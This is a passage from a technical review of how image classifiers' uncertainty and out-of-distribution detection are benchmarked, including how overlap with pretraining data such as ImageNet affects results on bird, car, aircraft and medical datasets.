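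MNIST is a poorer guide because, as in OOD detection, results on a very small dataset don't carry over reliably. On MNIST, stochastic variational inference, which learns a distribution for each weight instead of a single value, was by far the best method under heavy shift. It lost that lead on CIFAR-10, and Ovadia and colleagues found it difficult to get working on ImageNet.

### 523 ImageNet classifiers

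Galil and colleagues measured how well softmax confidence separates correct from incorrect answers in 523 public ImageNet classifiers. AUROC ranged from 77% to 88%, with a median of 85%. They report higher values on CIFAR-10, from 92% to 94%. A method's score on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to its score on the other.

A group of vision transformers did best. One reached 99% accuracy on the 47% of images it was most confident about (47% coverage), and 95% at 80% coverage. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, couldn't reach either accuracy at any coverage, though it was more accurate overall than ViT-B/32-SAM, a transformer that exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%.

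More pretraining data didn't guarantee better ranking. The highest AUROC, 88.5%, came from a ViT-L/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K. A larger transformer pretrained on 4 billion images from Google's JFT collection scored 87.7%, lower than eighteen transformers trained on ImageNet-21K, including one with only 22 million parameters. ViT-B/32-SAM belongs to a group of models with no extra pretraining that still ranked their answers very well.

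To isolate the effect of each training method, Galil and colleagues compared pairs of models with the same architecture and otherwise identical training. Knowledge distillation improved AUROC and ECE more than pretraining on ImageNet-21K did. Temperature scaling usually improved AUROC as well as calibration. It never changes the predicted class, but it can change how images rank by confidence, because its effect on an image's top probability depends on all of the image's logits.

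Calibration and ranking often favoured different models. Across all 523 models, a better AUROC tended to go with a lower ECE (rank correlation −0.44). But among 28 XCiT models, a family of transformers, the correlation was +0.76, so those with a better AUROC were usually worse calibrated.

Leakage of ImageNet test images into web-scale pretraining sets is the overlap most likely to affect this comparison. A CLIP model with a linear probe had an ECE of 1.3%, better than 96% of the other models, but outsiders can't search CLIP's pretraining images for leaks. The main analysis groups models by type of pretraining but doesn't check for leaked images. Leakage may have helped some models, but it isn't necessary for a high AUROC, since transformers without extra pretraining also achieved one.

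### Plex and the effect of larger pretraining sets

The 4-billion-image model in that comparison comes from *Plex*, in which Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) tried to build one model that does well on many tests of reliability. They pretrained vision transformers on ImageNet-21K or JFT, then added an efficient ensemble whose members share most of their weights and a last layer that models noise in the labels.

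The average ECE on the ordinary CIFAR and ImageNet test sets was below 2.5%, and the added components roughly halved it. They also lowered ECE by about 3 points on a group of shifted and relabelled test sets, regardless of the pretraining dataset. Models pretrained on JFT were consistently better calibrated than those pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

In the selective-prediction test, the model could refer the 0.5% of images it was least certain about to an oracle that always answers correctly. On ImageNet, the largest Plex model had an AUROC of 98% with JFT pretraining and 96% with ImageNet-21K pretraining. But ImageNet-21K pretraining was slightly better for separating ImageNet images from Places365 scenes, at 84.2% against 83.1% for JFT. A pretraining dataset that improves confidence on known classes may not be the best one for detecting new classes.

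Tran and colleagues compared the benefit across datasets and found no clear relation between performance and the amount of training data. Performance was generally lower on datasets unlike JFT, such as aerial photographs and microscope images of colorectal tissue. It was also lower on a pet dataset, although JFT contains many pictures of pets, but most of the breeds in that dataset are missing from JFT. They suggest that the difference between the pretraining and ID data matters more than the ID dataset's size. Their measure of overlap is informal, however, and some of these datasets may be harder for other reasons.

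Retinal scans are a useful check because they look nothing like web images. On a diabetic retinopathy diagnosis test, the largest Plex model reached 90.0% accuracy with JFT pretraining and 89.8% with ImageNet-21K. Earlier work trained ResNet-50s from scratch with a range of uncertainty methods, and its best single model reached 90.9% and its best ensemble 91.6%. But the ImageNet-21K version of Plex had the lowest ECE of the models in that comparison. Pretraining on unrelated images, or Plex's added components, may improve calibration without improving accuracy.

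Whether a larger model looks better can depend on whether it is tested on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers rose from 86.7% for the smallest Plex model to 87.7% for the largest. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 93.6% to 89.2%. Plex models get more than 99% of CIFAR-10 images right, so each CIFAR-10 figure depends on fewer than 100 errors among 10,000 test images, and some of the fall could be chance. The remaining errors may also be unusually hard to spot, for example because the image has a wrong label.

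### Birds, cars and products

A classifier's confidence normally refers to a fixed list of classes, so neither ECE nor selective prediction can test it on new classes. In *URL* (Uncertainty-aware Representation Learning), Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues (2023) evaluate the features instead. They train networks on ImageNet-1K and test them on three datasets (birds, cars and products sold online) without further training on those datasets.

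Each network turns an image into a feature vector e(x) and also gives it an uncertainty value u(x). The benchmark finds the image's nearest neighbour in the same test set. If both images belong to the same class, the feature vector counts as correct. The share of correct images is called Recall@1, and the new metric, R-AUROC, measures whether u(x) predicts the errors:

$$\text{R-AUROC} = \Pr\bigl(u(x_{\text{wrong}}) > u(x_{\text{right}})\bigr)$$

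For example, suppose two images with correct neighbours have uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.4, and two with wrong neighbours have 0.3 and 0.6. In three of the four possible pairs of a correct and a wrong case, the wrong one has the higher uncertainty, so the R-AUROC is 0.75. Random uncertainties would score 0.5 on average. The metric uses only the ranking of the uncertainties, which suits this setting because a network can't give a calibrated probability of error for a task whose classes aren't known yet.

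Kirchhof and colleagues tested eleven methods on a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The best average score was 0.569, from a method that learns without labels and represents each image as a probability distribution. A method that predicts the classifier's loss averaged 0.568. For reference, a ResNet-50 trained on other images of the test classes reached 0.68.

Kirchhof and colleagues found that most networks scored above 0.7 on ImageNet itself, but these scores barely predicted scores on the new datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.09. Scores on the new datasets correlated better, at 0.54, with how often a network gave a cropped ImageNet picture a higher uncertainty than the original. For anyone who chooses a pretrained model by its ImageNet uncertainty score, the 0.09 correlation is a more serious problem than modest overlap.

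However, the network has already been trained on images of birds, cars and many household objects, even though most of the individual species, car models and products in the test data are new to it. ImageNet-1K has about 60 bird classes. Some, such as indigo bunting and red-breasted merganser, are also in the bird dataset, while broader ones such as albatross and hummingbird cover several of its species. ImageNet-1K also has classes for convertibles, minivans and sports cars, although the car dataset divides cars by make and model. The products include toasters and mugs, which are both ImageNet-1K classes.

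This familiarity could raise the scores. A bird from a species in ImageNet-1K is likely to have a correct neighbour and low uncertainty, which improves R-AUROC without transfer to a new class. Few exact matches can affect the score, because the test uses only half of the bird classes. Broader familiarity with birds is probably more important and could favour methods that learn from ImageNet's labels. Neither effect is likely to change the main finding, because scores were low despite them.

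Kirchhof and colleagues require pretraining data to stay disjoint from the three test datasets, and hope that leakage is unlikely because these datasets are commonly used to test models on new classes. Neither measure addresses the birds in ImageNet-1K. Retraining the networks without ImageNet-1K's bird and vehicle classes would show how much those classes contribute to the results. The benchmark also selects each method's settings on validation classes from the same three datasets, so a user with no data from the new domain might get worse results.

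### Ambiguous images and different kinds of uncertainty

Some errors in these tests may come from the labels. Each ImageNet photograph is labeled with one object even if it shows several, so a classifier that confidently predicts another object in the photograph appears overconfident. ID contamination causes a similar problem in OOD test sets.

Multiple human labels offer a partial remedy. CIFAR-10H has more than 50 labels per image on average, and Tran and colleagues built a similar set for ImageNet, called ImageNet ReaL-H, from the individual answers in an earlier relabelling project. They compare the distribution of human labels with the model's probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

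$$D(x) = \sum_{y} p_{\text{human}}(y \mid x)\, \ln \frac{p_{\text{human}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x)}$$

If 70% of people see a cat and 30% see a dog, a model that assigns 99% to cat and 1% to dog has a divergence of 0.78. A model that assigns 60% to cat and 40% to dog has a divergence of 0.02, though it is less confident in the most common answer.

Modeling label noise in the last layer helped on both datasets. Among single models, the full Plex model did best on ImageNet ReaL-H but fell behind on CIFAR-10H, so the choice of dataset again affected the ranking.

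ImageNet ReaL-H also depends partly on other classifiers. The relabelling project didn't send an image to human annotators if a set of models all agreed with its original label. Tran and colleagues treat those images as if every annotator had agreed. If the models all missed the ambiguity in an image, the benchmark would count that image as certain, and a new network that also missed it would score well. Collecting human labels for a sample of these images would show how often this happens.

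Human disagreement reflects aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the image itself, such as when it is blurred or ambiguous. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, such as when it encounters an unfamiliar object. Ideally, a system would score each separately, so that a user could respond to aleatoric uncertainty by taking a better photograph and to epistemic uncertainty by collecting more training data.

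Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested a wide range of methods on ImageNet and found none that provides such a pair of scores in practice. They also found that performance is levelling off on tests of overall predictive uncertainty, but more specialised tests remain harder. A high score for predicting errors therefore doesn't mean that a method can tell an ambiguous image from an unfamiliar one.

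The URL benchmark shows that the mix of test images can change which methods rank best. Its R-AUROC correlated strongly with human disagreement on five further datasets, including CIFAR-10H (a rank correlation of 0.80 across models). But the methods that best ranked images within the new datasets were often not the best at separating those datasets from ImageNet. When Kirchhof and colleagues mixed ImageNet and new images in equal parts, methods ranked mostly by how well they separated the two. A test with that mixture is largely an OOD benchmark, so pretraining exposure to the new classes can affect it in the same way.

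### Recent work with pretrained backbones

Small ID datasets remain common in calibration research. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026), which proposes a new calibration method, tests its image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The results from MNIST, CIFAR-10H and Plex are reasons to repeat such tests on a larger dataset before assuming a ranking will hold there.

*Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), a software library with its own benchmark, follows the standard sequence of pretraining on ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K. It repeats the whole sequence three times to make an ensemble of ViT-B/16 networks, which raises accuracy from 80.67% for a single network to 82.19%. After temperature scaling, the ensemble could classify 67.9% of the images at a 5% error rate. At 80% coverage, its error rate was 8.49%, compared with 5% for the strong transformer in Galil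 and colleagues' study. The three networks have different random seeds but the same pretraining images, so averaging them wouldn't remove an effect of overlap.

Other recent tests vary the backbone. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) compares random starting weights, DINO and DINOv2 on CIFAR-100, and also uses datasets of flowers, textures and pets. This set-up resembles how people adapt pretrained models to small datasets, but it can't isolate the effect of overlap because DINO and DINOv2 differ in both training method and pretraining data.

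The relevance of pretraining data is easier to judge for medical images. *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026) reports that pretraining without labels on medical images generally led to less uncertain predictions. Temperature scaling and label smoothing, which trains the network towards less extreme probabilities, improved calibration but didn't fully remove the differences between models with different pretraining data. The paper also tests conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible classes that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. The models' calibration didn't reliably predict the size of these sets, so a hospital that wants short lists of possible diagnoses would have to compare the models' set sizes directly.

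## Can the overlap be removed while keeping ImageNet?

Researchers can reduce the overlap while keeping ImageNet by training from scratch, pretraining on different images, dividing one dataset into known and unknown classes, or enlarging the ID dataset and collecting unknown images from outside it. Each approach leaves some overlap, and most lower accuracy or make results harder to compare with published ones. Much of the evidence comes from the Semantic Shift Benchmark of Vaze and colleagues, which has one ImageNet task and three smaller ones.

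### Known and unknown birds, cars and aircraft

The three smaller tasks each divide a fine-grained dataset, in which every class is a variant of one kind of thing, so it is clear what a new class is. Vaze and colleagues give the example of a classifier that knows only Labradors and British Shorthair cats. Nothing in its training shows whether a poodle is a new class or another dog. A classifier that knows 100 bird species has much better evidence that classes are species.

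| Task | Known classes | Easy unknown classes | Hard unknown classes | What makes an unknown class hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 100 | 32 | 68 | It shares many visual attributes with a known species |
| Cars | 98 | 76 | 22 | It has the make and model of a known car, but another body type or year |
| Aircraft | 50 | 20 | 30 | It has the same manufacturer as a known aircraft |

The hard column includes the classes that Vaze and colleagues label "medium", because they merge the two groups when they report results.

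For birds, the dataset records 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. If the vector m_u lists how often each attribute appears in photographs of species u, the similarity of an unknown species to the known set C is

$$s(u) = \max_{c \in C} \frac{m_u^{\top} m_c}{\lVert m_u\rVert\,\lVert m_c\rVert}$$

If there were only two attributes, species with frequencies of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) would have a similarity of 0.99, while (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) would have a similarity of 0.22. Vaze and colleagues sampled a million possible sets of 100 known species and kept the one that made the unknown species hardest. They are less confident about the car levels, which are based on names, because cars with similar names don't always look alike.

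In *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, Lang (2024) made new splits of another large fine-grained dataset and found that the best method depended heavily on the difficulty level, meaning how different the unknown classes were from the known ones.

### Training from scratch

A network trained from random weights on only the ID training set cannot have learned the unknown classes from an earlier dataset. With ImageNet-1K as the ID dataset, the standard public ResNet-50 can be used as is, because it has no separate pretraining stage. However, detection is weaker without pretraining on a larger dataset. On NINCO, the best FPR95 was on average about 19 points higher for networks trained on ImageNet-1K alone than for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

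Results can worsen more on small datasets. *SphOR* compares ImageNet weights with random starting weights on the bird, car and aircraft tasks. The table covers a standard classifier and the paper's own method, which arranges the classes in separate directions on a sphere before training the last layer. Both use maximum logit as the detector. Each cell shows the result with ImageNet pretraining, followed by the result from random weights.

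| Task | Training method | ID accuracy | AUROC, easy | AUROC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Standard | 85.2% / 53.2% | 83.2% / 68.4% | 74.0% / 61.8% |
| Birds | Spherical | 90.8% / 82.7% | 91.7% / 87.5% | 83.3% / 77.5% |
| Cars | Standard | 89.3% / 76.5% | 84.0% / 79.3% | 76.6% / 71.2% |
| Cars | Spherical | 96.3% / 94.4% | 94.1% / 93.0% | 83.1% / 81.1% |
| Aircraft | Standard | 80.2% / 78.2% | 85.2% / 78.7% | 73.7% / 72.2% |
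| Aircraft | Spherical | 90.6% / 88.3% | 91.5% / 89.7% | 81.1% / 81.5% |

The losses are largest for birds. Exposure through ImageNet could explain this, since ImageNet-1K has about 60 bird classes but none for individual aircraft variants. A shortage of training images could also explain it, since the bird task has only about 30 training photographs per known species, compared with about 42 per car model and 67 per aircraft variant. Starting from random weights removes everything the backbone learned from ImageNet, not only what it learned about the test classes.

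Both methods start from the same kind of ImageNet weights, so they have the same exposure. Without those weights, the standard classifier loses about 15 points on easy birds, while the spherical method loses only 4. Much of the standard classifier's loss therefore probably comes from how poorly it learns from a few thousand images. The spherical method's results with and without the weights differ by at most 6 points on any task, and exposure presumably accounts for only part of that.

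AUROC understates the loss because it ignores whether an accepted bird gets the right name. The open-set classification rate (OSCR) counts both. For each threshold, let CCR be the share of known images that the system accepts and labels correctly, and FPR the share of unknown images that it accepts. Then

$$\text{OSCR} = \int_0^1 \text{CCR}\; d(\text{FPR})$$

On easy birds, the standard classifier's OSCR falls from 74.4% to 43.4% without ImageNet, about twice the fall in AUROC.

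Training from scratch can also change how methods rank. With ImageNet weights, supervised contrastive learning, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space, ranks second of five training methods on easy cars. From random weights it ranks last, at 75.2% AUROC against 90.9%. *SphOR* took most of its settings from earlier work instead of tuning them, so poor tuning may explain part of the drop. Either way, a ranking from random weights may not help someone deploying a pretrained network.

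### Pretraining on Places instead

Researchers usually pretrain on ImageNet before fine-tuning on birds or cars. Vaze and colleagues reject this for their three fine-grained tasks because some of the classes also appear in ImageNet. They start instead from a ResNet-50 pretrained on Places with MoCo v2, which uses no labels, and then train the whole network on the known classes. With the maximum logit as the score, this approach reached AUROCs of 88.3% on the easy bird split and 79.3% on the hard one, and 90.7% and 82.3% on the corresponding aircraft splits.

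Training the backbone on Places removes ImageNet's labelled birds and vehicles, but Places has cars in its street scenes and birds in its photographs of lakes and gardens. The training data therefore probably includes some of the test subjects, though without labels naming them and seldom in close-up.

Another drawback is that fewer Places checkpoints are available. *SphOR* used ImageNet and random weights because the original study's Places weights could not be obtained. Some of the same researchers later returned to Places in *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which uses a ResNet-50 pretrained on Places365 with scene labels, and images 224 pixels wide. Vaze and colleagues pretrained without labels and used 448-pixel images.

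These differences make comparisons between the papers confusing. The standard classifier scored about 5 points higher on birds with Places pretraining in the original study than with ImageNet pretraining in *SphOR*. If overlap had greatly inflated the ImageNet result, we would expect the opposite. But when Bahavan and colleagues ran the spherical method from Places weights, it scored only 82.2% on easy birds and 70.9% on hard ones, below the original study's results from random weights.

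Image size may explain part of this, since bird species can differ in small markings. The training schedules also differ. A fair comparison would train one method with identical settings, starting from random weights, Places weights, ImageNet weights, and weights pretrained on ImageNet without birds. The last option would remove exposure to labelled birds while keeping most of what makes ImageNet useful, but it would require a new pretraining run.

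The choice of starting weights and settings can easily affect results more than a new method does. *SmoothOperator* adjusts how strongly training softens each image's label. With maximum logit as the score, this raises AUROC by at most 1.5 points in any of the paper's 24 comparisons. A paper that changed the pretraining along with the method could not attribute a gain of that size to the method.

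### Unknown classes from the rest of ImageNet

For their ImageNet task, Vaze and colleagues use all of ImageNet-1K as the known classes and take the unknown classes from a cleaned version of ImageNet-21K with about 11,000 classes. Known and unknown images then come from the same larger collection, which avoids confusing new classes with new sources. *The Semantic Shift Benchmark*, a short paper on this task, criticises other benchmarks for that confusion.

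Vaze and colleagues measure difficulty by the distance between classes in WordNet's hierarchy. If d(u, c) is the number of steps from unknown class u to known class c, each unknown class has a total distance of

$$D(u) = \sum_{c \in C} d(u, c)$$

They sort the classes by D and choose 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard ones. Maximum logit on a ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 78.7% on the easy set and 72.8% on the hard set. The choice of unknown classes matters more here than their number, since increasing the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points.

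Adding up an unknown class's distances to all the known classes can hide a close match. Suppose there are three known classes, and one unknown class is 2, 14 and 14 steps from them while another is 8 steps from each. The first has the larger total, 30 compared with 24, so it counts as easier even though it is a sibling of a known class. The bird task avoids this by using only the most similar known species. A revised ImageNet split could similarly use only the distance to the nearest known class.

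This design works well for a backbone trained only on ImageNet-1K, because that backbone was never trained on labels for the unknown classes. But over 40% of the audited images in each set show an ImageNet-1K object, and a backbone pretrained on ImageNet-21K has trained on the unknown classes with their labels. Removing the benchmark's 2,000 unknown classes from the pretraining data could solve the second problem. About 9,000 of the 11,000 classes would remain, so the backbone would probably lose little general ability, but every network in the comparison would need to be pretrained again.

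### ImageNet-X divides ImageNet-1K itself

In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) build the ImageNet-X benchmark by splitting the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K into 500 known and 500 unknown classes. They group the classes by their immediate parent in WordNet and divide each group in half, so that dalmatians, for example, are known and Great Pyrenees are unknown. The test has 25,000 images from known classes and 25,000 from unknown classes.

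Not every class has such a close counterpart. The 1,000 classes have 558 parents, so at least 116 parents must have only one class. If fewer did, there would be more than 1,000 classes, because every other parent has at least two. A class without a sibling goes to one side of the split, and the other side may not have a similar one.

Noda and colleagues tested nine CLIP-based detectors. The zero-shot detectors use no ID training images, and the few-shot detectors learn from up to 16 per class. The table gives AUROC for five of the nine. "Common" combines iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, and "hard" combines SSB-hard and NINCO. Both use all of ImageNet-1K as ID.

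| Detector | Common | Hard | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM (zero-shot) | 90.5% | 63.7% | 74.3% | 68.8% |
| NegLabel (zero-shot) | 94.8% | 70.4% | 72.2% | 68.5% |
| CLIPN (zero-shot) | 93.8% | 82.5% | 77.1% | 69.8% |
| CoOp (few-shot) | 92.4% | 67.5% | 76.6% | 69.4% |
| NegPrompt (few-shot) | 92.7% | 76.9% | 81.0% | 75.1% |

NegLabel ranks first of the nine detectors on the common sets and second to last on ImageNet-X. It compares each image with additional labels that stand for unknown things, which may help less when the unknown class is another breed of dog. Across all nine, the ranking on ImageNet-X has a correlation of 0.22 with the ranking on the common sets and 0.63 with the ranking on the hard ones. ImageNet-X therefore adds information, although nine detectors are too few for precise correlations.

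Taking the known and unknown classes from the same source doesn't solve the exposure problem. Someone who downloads an ImageNet-1K backbone and trains a new last layer on the 500 known classes still has a backbone that learned from labelled pictures of both dalmatians and Great Pyrenees. Its features were optimised to separate the same classes that are used in the test. The exposure is more direct than in the split outside ImageNet-1K, where the same backbone has had no labels for the unknown classes. The CLIP models in the table weren't trained on ImageNet's labels, but their web images almost certainly include both breeds.

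Training a new backbone on only the 500 known classes would remove the labelled exposure. This would be far more practical than training from scratch on birds, because half of ImageNet-1K has about 600,000 images. But existing checkpoints could not be used for the test, so a fair comparison would require retraining each architecture. Great Pyrenees dogs in the background of other photographs would also remain unless someone removed them.

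**ImageNet-FS-X** adds changes in appearance. Noda and colleagues split ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C into the same known and unknown classes. In the usual full-spectrum test, only the known classes include altered images. Here both groups do, so a detector can't do well just by accepting or rejecting drawings.

All nine detectors score 3.7 to 7.3 points lower than on ImageNet-X, but their order hardly changes, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Noda and colleagues conclude that few-shot learning makes detectors more sensitive to changes in appearance. The evidence is thin, because the few-shot detectors drop by 5.9 points on average and the zero-shot ones by 5.3, and CLIPN, a zero-shot detector, drops the most.

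A third benchmark, Wilds-FS-X, applies the same idea to camera-trap photographs of animals and to satellite images. The rankings change again on the animal photographs, where NegPrompt, the best detector on ImageNet-X, is the worst at 57.6% and NegLabel is the best at 78.7%. But frames without any animal count as unknown there, and a detector can reject those without telling species apart. On the satellite images, all nine detectors score between 51% and 57%. CLIP without further training classifies only about a fifth of the known satellite images correctly, so it probably lacks the features the task requires.

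### A larger ID dataset and the Species images

Researchers can also use ImageNet-21K as the ID dataset instead of keeping it out of pretraining. All of its classes are then known, so the unknown images have to come from elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues built the Species dataset for this purpose from photographs of species that ImageNet-21K doesn't list. If a network is trained only on ImageNet-21K, none of these species is a label at any stage of its training.

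Subjects outside the ID dataset are harder to find when that dataset is larger. Those that remain are mostly obscure relatives of known classes, so the test is of little use for judging performance on unfamiliar machines, buildings or household objects. Known objects are also harder to keep out of the pictures. More than half of the audited Species images already show an ImageNet-1K object, and under the same rule the share for the larger ImageNet-21K must be at least as high.

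ImageNet-21K's hierarchy also makes it harder to define which images are out-of-distribution. Vaze and colleagues note that an elephant can be labelled a mammal, a vertebrate or an animal. If the ID dataset includes such broad classes, an unlisted mammal still belongs to a known class. A benchmark would have to restrict the ID labels to narrow classes, or test whether the system detects when its most specific label is too specific.

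Changing the ID dataset also means training and evaluating classifiers with many thousands of outputs, with few published detector results to compare against. The change only helps for backbones trained on nothing beyond ImageNet-21K. Wild species are among the most photographed subjects on the web, so the training data for a CLIP or DINOv2 backbone may well include them.

### Reporting results by overlap group

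None of these approaches is practical for every public backbone. It is easier to keep the existing checkpoint and report results separately for classes that match its pretraining labels and classes that don't. The bird task shows how this would work.

The first step is to compare all 200 species with the ImageNet-1K classes, preferably by scientific name, since common names vary. Some species, such as the indigo bunting, match a class exactly, while others, such as the hummingbirds, match only a broader one. A cautious count would treat both kinds as matches but list them separately. Species without a match still have relatives in ImageNet-1K.

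Vaze and colleagues report that classes overlap but don't count them, so the numbers below are invented to show the method. Suppose that 30 of the 100 known species and 40 of the 100 unknown species have a match, and that every species has the same number of test images. A detector on an ImageNet backbone might then have these AUROCs:

| | 40 matched unknown species | 60 unmatched unknown species |
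|---|---|---|
| **30 matched known species** | 90% | 84% |
| **70 unmatched known species** | 86% | 78% |

The usual single score is the average of the four, weighted by the share of image pairs in each group:

$$\text{AUROC} = 0.12 \times 90\% + 0.18 \times 84\% + 0.28 \times 86\% + 0.42 \times 78\% \approx 82.8\%$$

The score for species without a match on either side is almost 5 points lower. A second backbone without the pretraining can help separate the effect of exposure from a difference in difficulty, as in the before-and-after comparison on NINCO. Suppose that, for the 70 unmatched known species, a network trained from scratch scores 74% against the matched unknowns and 70% against the unmatched ones, and that ImageNet pretraining adds 12 points for matched unknowns and 8 for unmatched ones. The 4-point difference between these gains is an estimate of the effect of exposure.

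As with NINCO, the number of classes limits the precision of such an estimate, and with 100 unknown species a 4-point effect could still be due to chance. Repeating the experiment with several choices of known and unknown species would help more than adding photographs of the same species.

Another option is to put all 70 matched species in the known half, which would remove direct matches from the unknown half while keeping the ImageNet checkpoint. But most known species would then be familiar from pretraining and none of the unknown ones would be, so a detector could score well by recognising ImageNet's birds, even if it had not learned which species belong to the task. It would be fairer to put matched species in both halves and report results separately for matched and unmatched species in each.

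## What is gained by using a different in-distribution dataset?

Taking the ID data from a field such as medicine can remove most of the backbone's exposure to unknown classes without retraining it. An ImageNet-1K backbone has had no labels for tumour cells under a microscope or for anything much like them, whereas even the bird species that have no match in ImageNet-1K have close relatives there. Using medical data also gives the test a practical meaning, since hospitals buy new scanners and see patients with conditions that a classifier wasn't trained on.

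### Three medical ID datasets

Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, built three benchmarks from 14 medical datasets and ran 24 post-hoc detectors on them.

| | MIDOG | PhaKIR | OASIS-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID images | Microscope images of one tumour type, from one scanner | Smoke-free video frames of gallbladder surgery | T1-weighted MRI scans of the brain |
| ID classes | Dividing cells, look-alikes, other tissue | Six instruments, no instrument | Cognitively normal, Alzheimer's disease |
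| Covariate shift | Two other scanners | Medium and heavy smoke | T2-weighted scans, a withheld scanner |
| Near-OOD sets | Other tumour types, from humans and dogs | Other instruments, including robotic ones | Strokes, brain tumours, CT scans |
| Far-OOD sets | Cervical and breast cells with other stains | Bowel polyps, eye surgery | MRI scans of the heart and abdomen |
| Network | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | R(2+1)D, a video network |
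| Pretraining | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-1K | Kinetics-400, videos of human actions |
| ID test images | 251 | 427 | 181 |

T1- and T2-weighted MRI scans show the same tissue with different contrast. Gutbrod and colleagues started all three networks from pretrained weights, then updated every weight on the medical images.

The detectors that perform best on ImageNet-1K are not the best on this dataset. The table shows near-OOD AUROC for seven well-known detectors, next to their OpenOOD v1.5 results on ImageNet-1K.

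| Detector | ImageNet-1K | MIDOG | PhaKIR | OASIS-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | 78.2% | 56.0% | 40.2% | 76.5% |
| ReAct | 77.4% | 57.4% | 48.4% | 70.2% |
| Maximum logit | 76.5% | 56.6% | 40.2% | 49.5% |
| MSP | 76.0% | 55.9% | 50.2% | 53.5% |
| ViM | 72.1% | 62.7% | 81.1% | 98.4% |
| k-NN | 71.1% | 61.6% | 55.4% | 97.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.4% | 63.2% | 76.5% | 96.2% |

The ranking of these seven detectors by their average over the medical benchmarks has a rank correlation of −0.61 with their ImageNet-1K ranking. Seven detectors are too few for a precise estimate, but someone who picked ASH for its ImageNet score would have done worse than chance on PhaKIR. Feature-based detectors do better on the medical data, and Gutbrod and colleagues consider ViM the closest to a good all-round choice.

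The logit-based detectors fail on PhaKIR because the classifier is often more confident about unknown instruments than about known ones. Its average confidence is 79% when it labels an ID image "grasper", but 94% when it gives that label to images of robotic instruments. Those images cluster near the grasper class in feature space, so the classifier seems to use that class as a default for any unfamiliar instrument.

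Gutbrod and colleagues hypothesize that feature-based detectors benefit from the lower variety of medical images and the small number of classes, which may produce more compact clusters. k-NN was also the best post-hoc method on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, so the number of classes may explain part of the change in ranking, independently of the medical content.

### Tumour type or scanner?

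The multi-layer form of Mahalanobis distance, which also uses features from early in the network, has the highest average near-OOD AUROC, 96.1%. MIDOG can be used to check what this detector responds to, because two of its near-OOD sets come from the same laboratory, scanner and staining procedure as the ID images, so only the tumour type changes. In the other five, the source changes too. The averages below come from the published AUROC for each set.

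| Detector | Same tumour type, new scanner | New tumour type, new source | New tumour type, same source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, multi-layer | 99.2% | 99.5% | 72.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 58.6% | 65.3% | 58.1% |
| ViM | 59.7% | 65.2% | 56.3% |
| k-NN | 58.0% | 63.5% | 56.9% |
| ASH | 53.9% | 55.6% | 57.2% |
| MSP | 53.4% | 55.5% | 56.9% |

The multi-layer detector flags a new scanner almost perfectly, even when the tumour type is familiar, but it does much worse when only the tumour type changes. Gutbrod and colleagues draw the same conclusion and mark the detector's results as potentially misleading. The detector also had an advantage because it learned how to weight the layers from validation data that included OOD images.

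The other feature-based detectors show the same pattern more weakly. ViM beats MSP by almost 10 points when the source changes and falls slightly behind it when the source stays the same. Much of the advantage of feature-based detectors on MIDOG therefore seems to come from differences in source. Moving to medical images removed the overlap with ImageNet's classes but introduced scanners and stains as new cues.

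Whether this is a flaw depends on what the hospital wants. Gutbrod and colleagues argue that a medical system should often flag a change of scanner, because training data are scarce and the classifier may perform poorly on the new images. They therefore score covariate shift separately instead of counting those images as in-distribution, as full-spectrum evaluation does. Under that policy, the multi-layer detector is useful. But if a hospital replaced its scanner and the classifier still worked well on the new images, the detector would reject nearly all of them.

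### When the labels don't change

Some of the "unknown" medical images show classes that the classifier knows. MIDOG has dividing cells and look-alikes in every tumour type, so a dividing cell from a dog's tumour still belongs to one of the classifier's classes. The CT scans in OASIS-3 come from the same group of people as the MRI scans and have the same two diagnoses. Under the usual definition, both would be covariate shift.

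Gutbrod and colleagues deliberately depart from that definition, classing a dataset as near-OOD if it differs enough that one can reasonably expect the classifier to become unreliable. This suits medicine better than comparing class names, but it depends on a prediction about accuracy instead of a fact about labels. For MIDOG, researchers could test the prediction by measuring how often the classifier correctly labels cells from the other tumours. If the classifier does well on one tumour type, a detector is right to accept those images, but the benchmark counts this as an error.

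The small test sets also limit the conclusions. An AUROC near 57% on MIDOG's 251 ID test crops would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points even if the crops were independent. They come from only five slides, so the real margin is probably wider. All of PhaKIR's ID test images come from one operation. Adding more data would require more expert work. For example, researchers had to grade the smoke in each operation to identify the smoke-free frames, and the Alzheimer's labels depend on clinical diagnoses made close to the date of each scan.

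### Retinal scans

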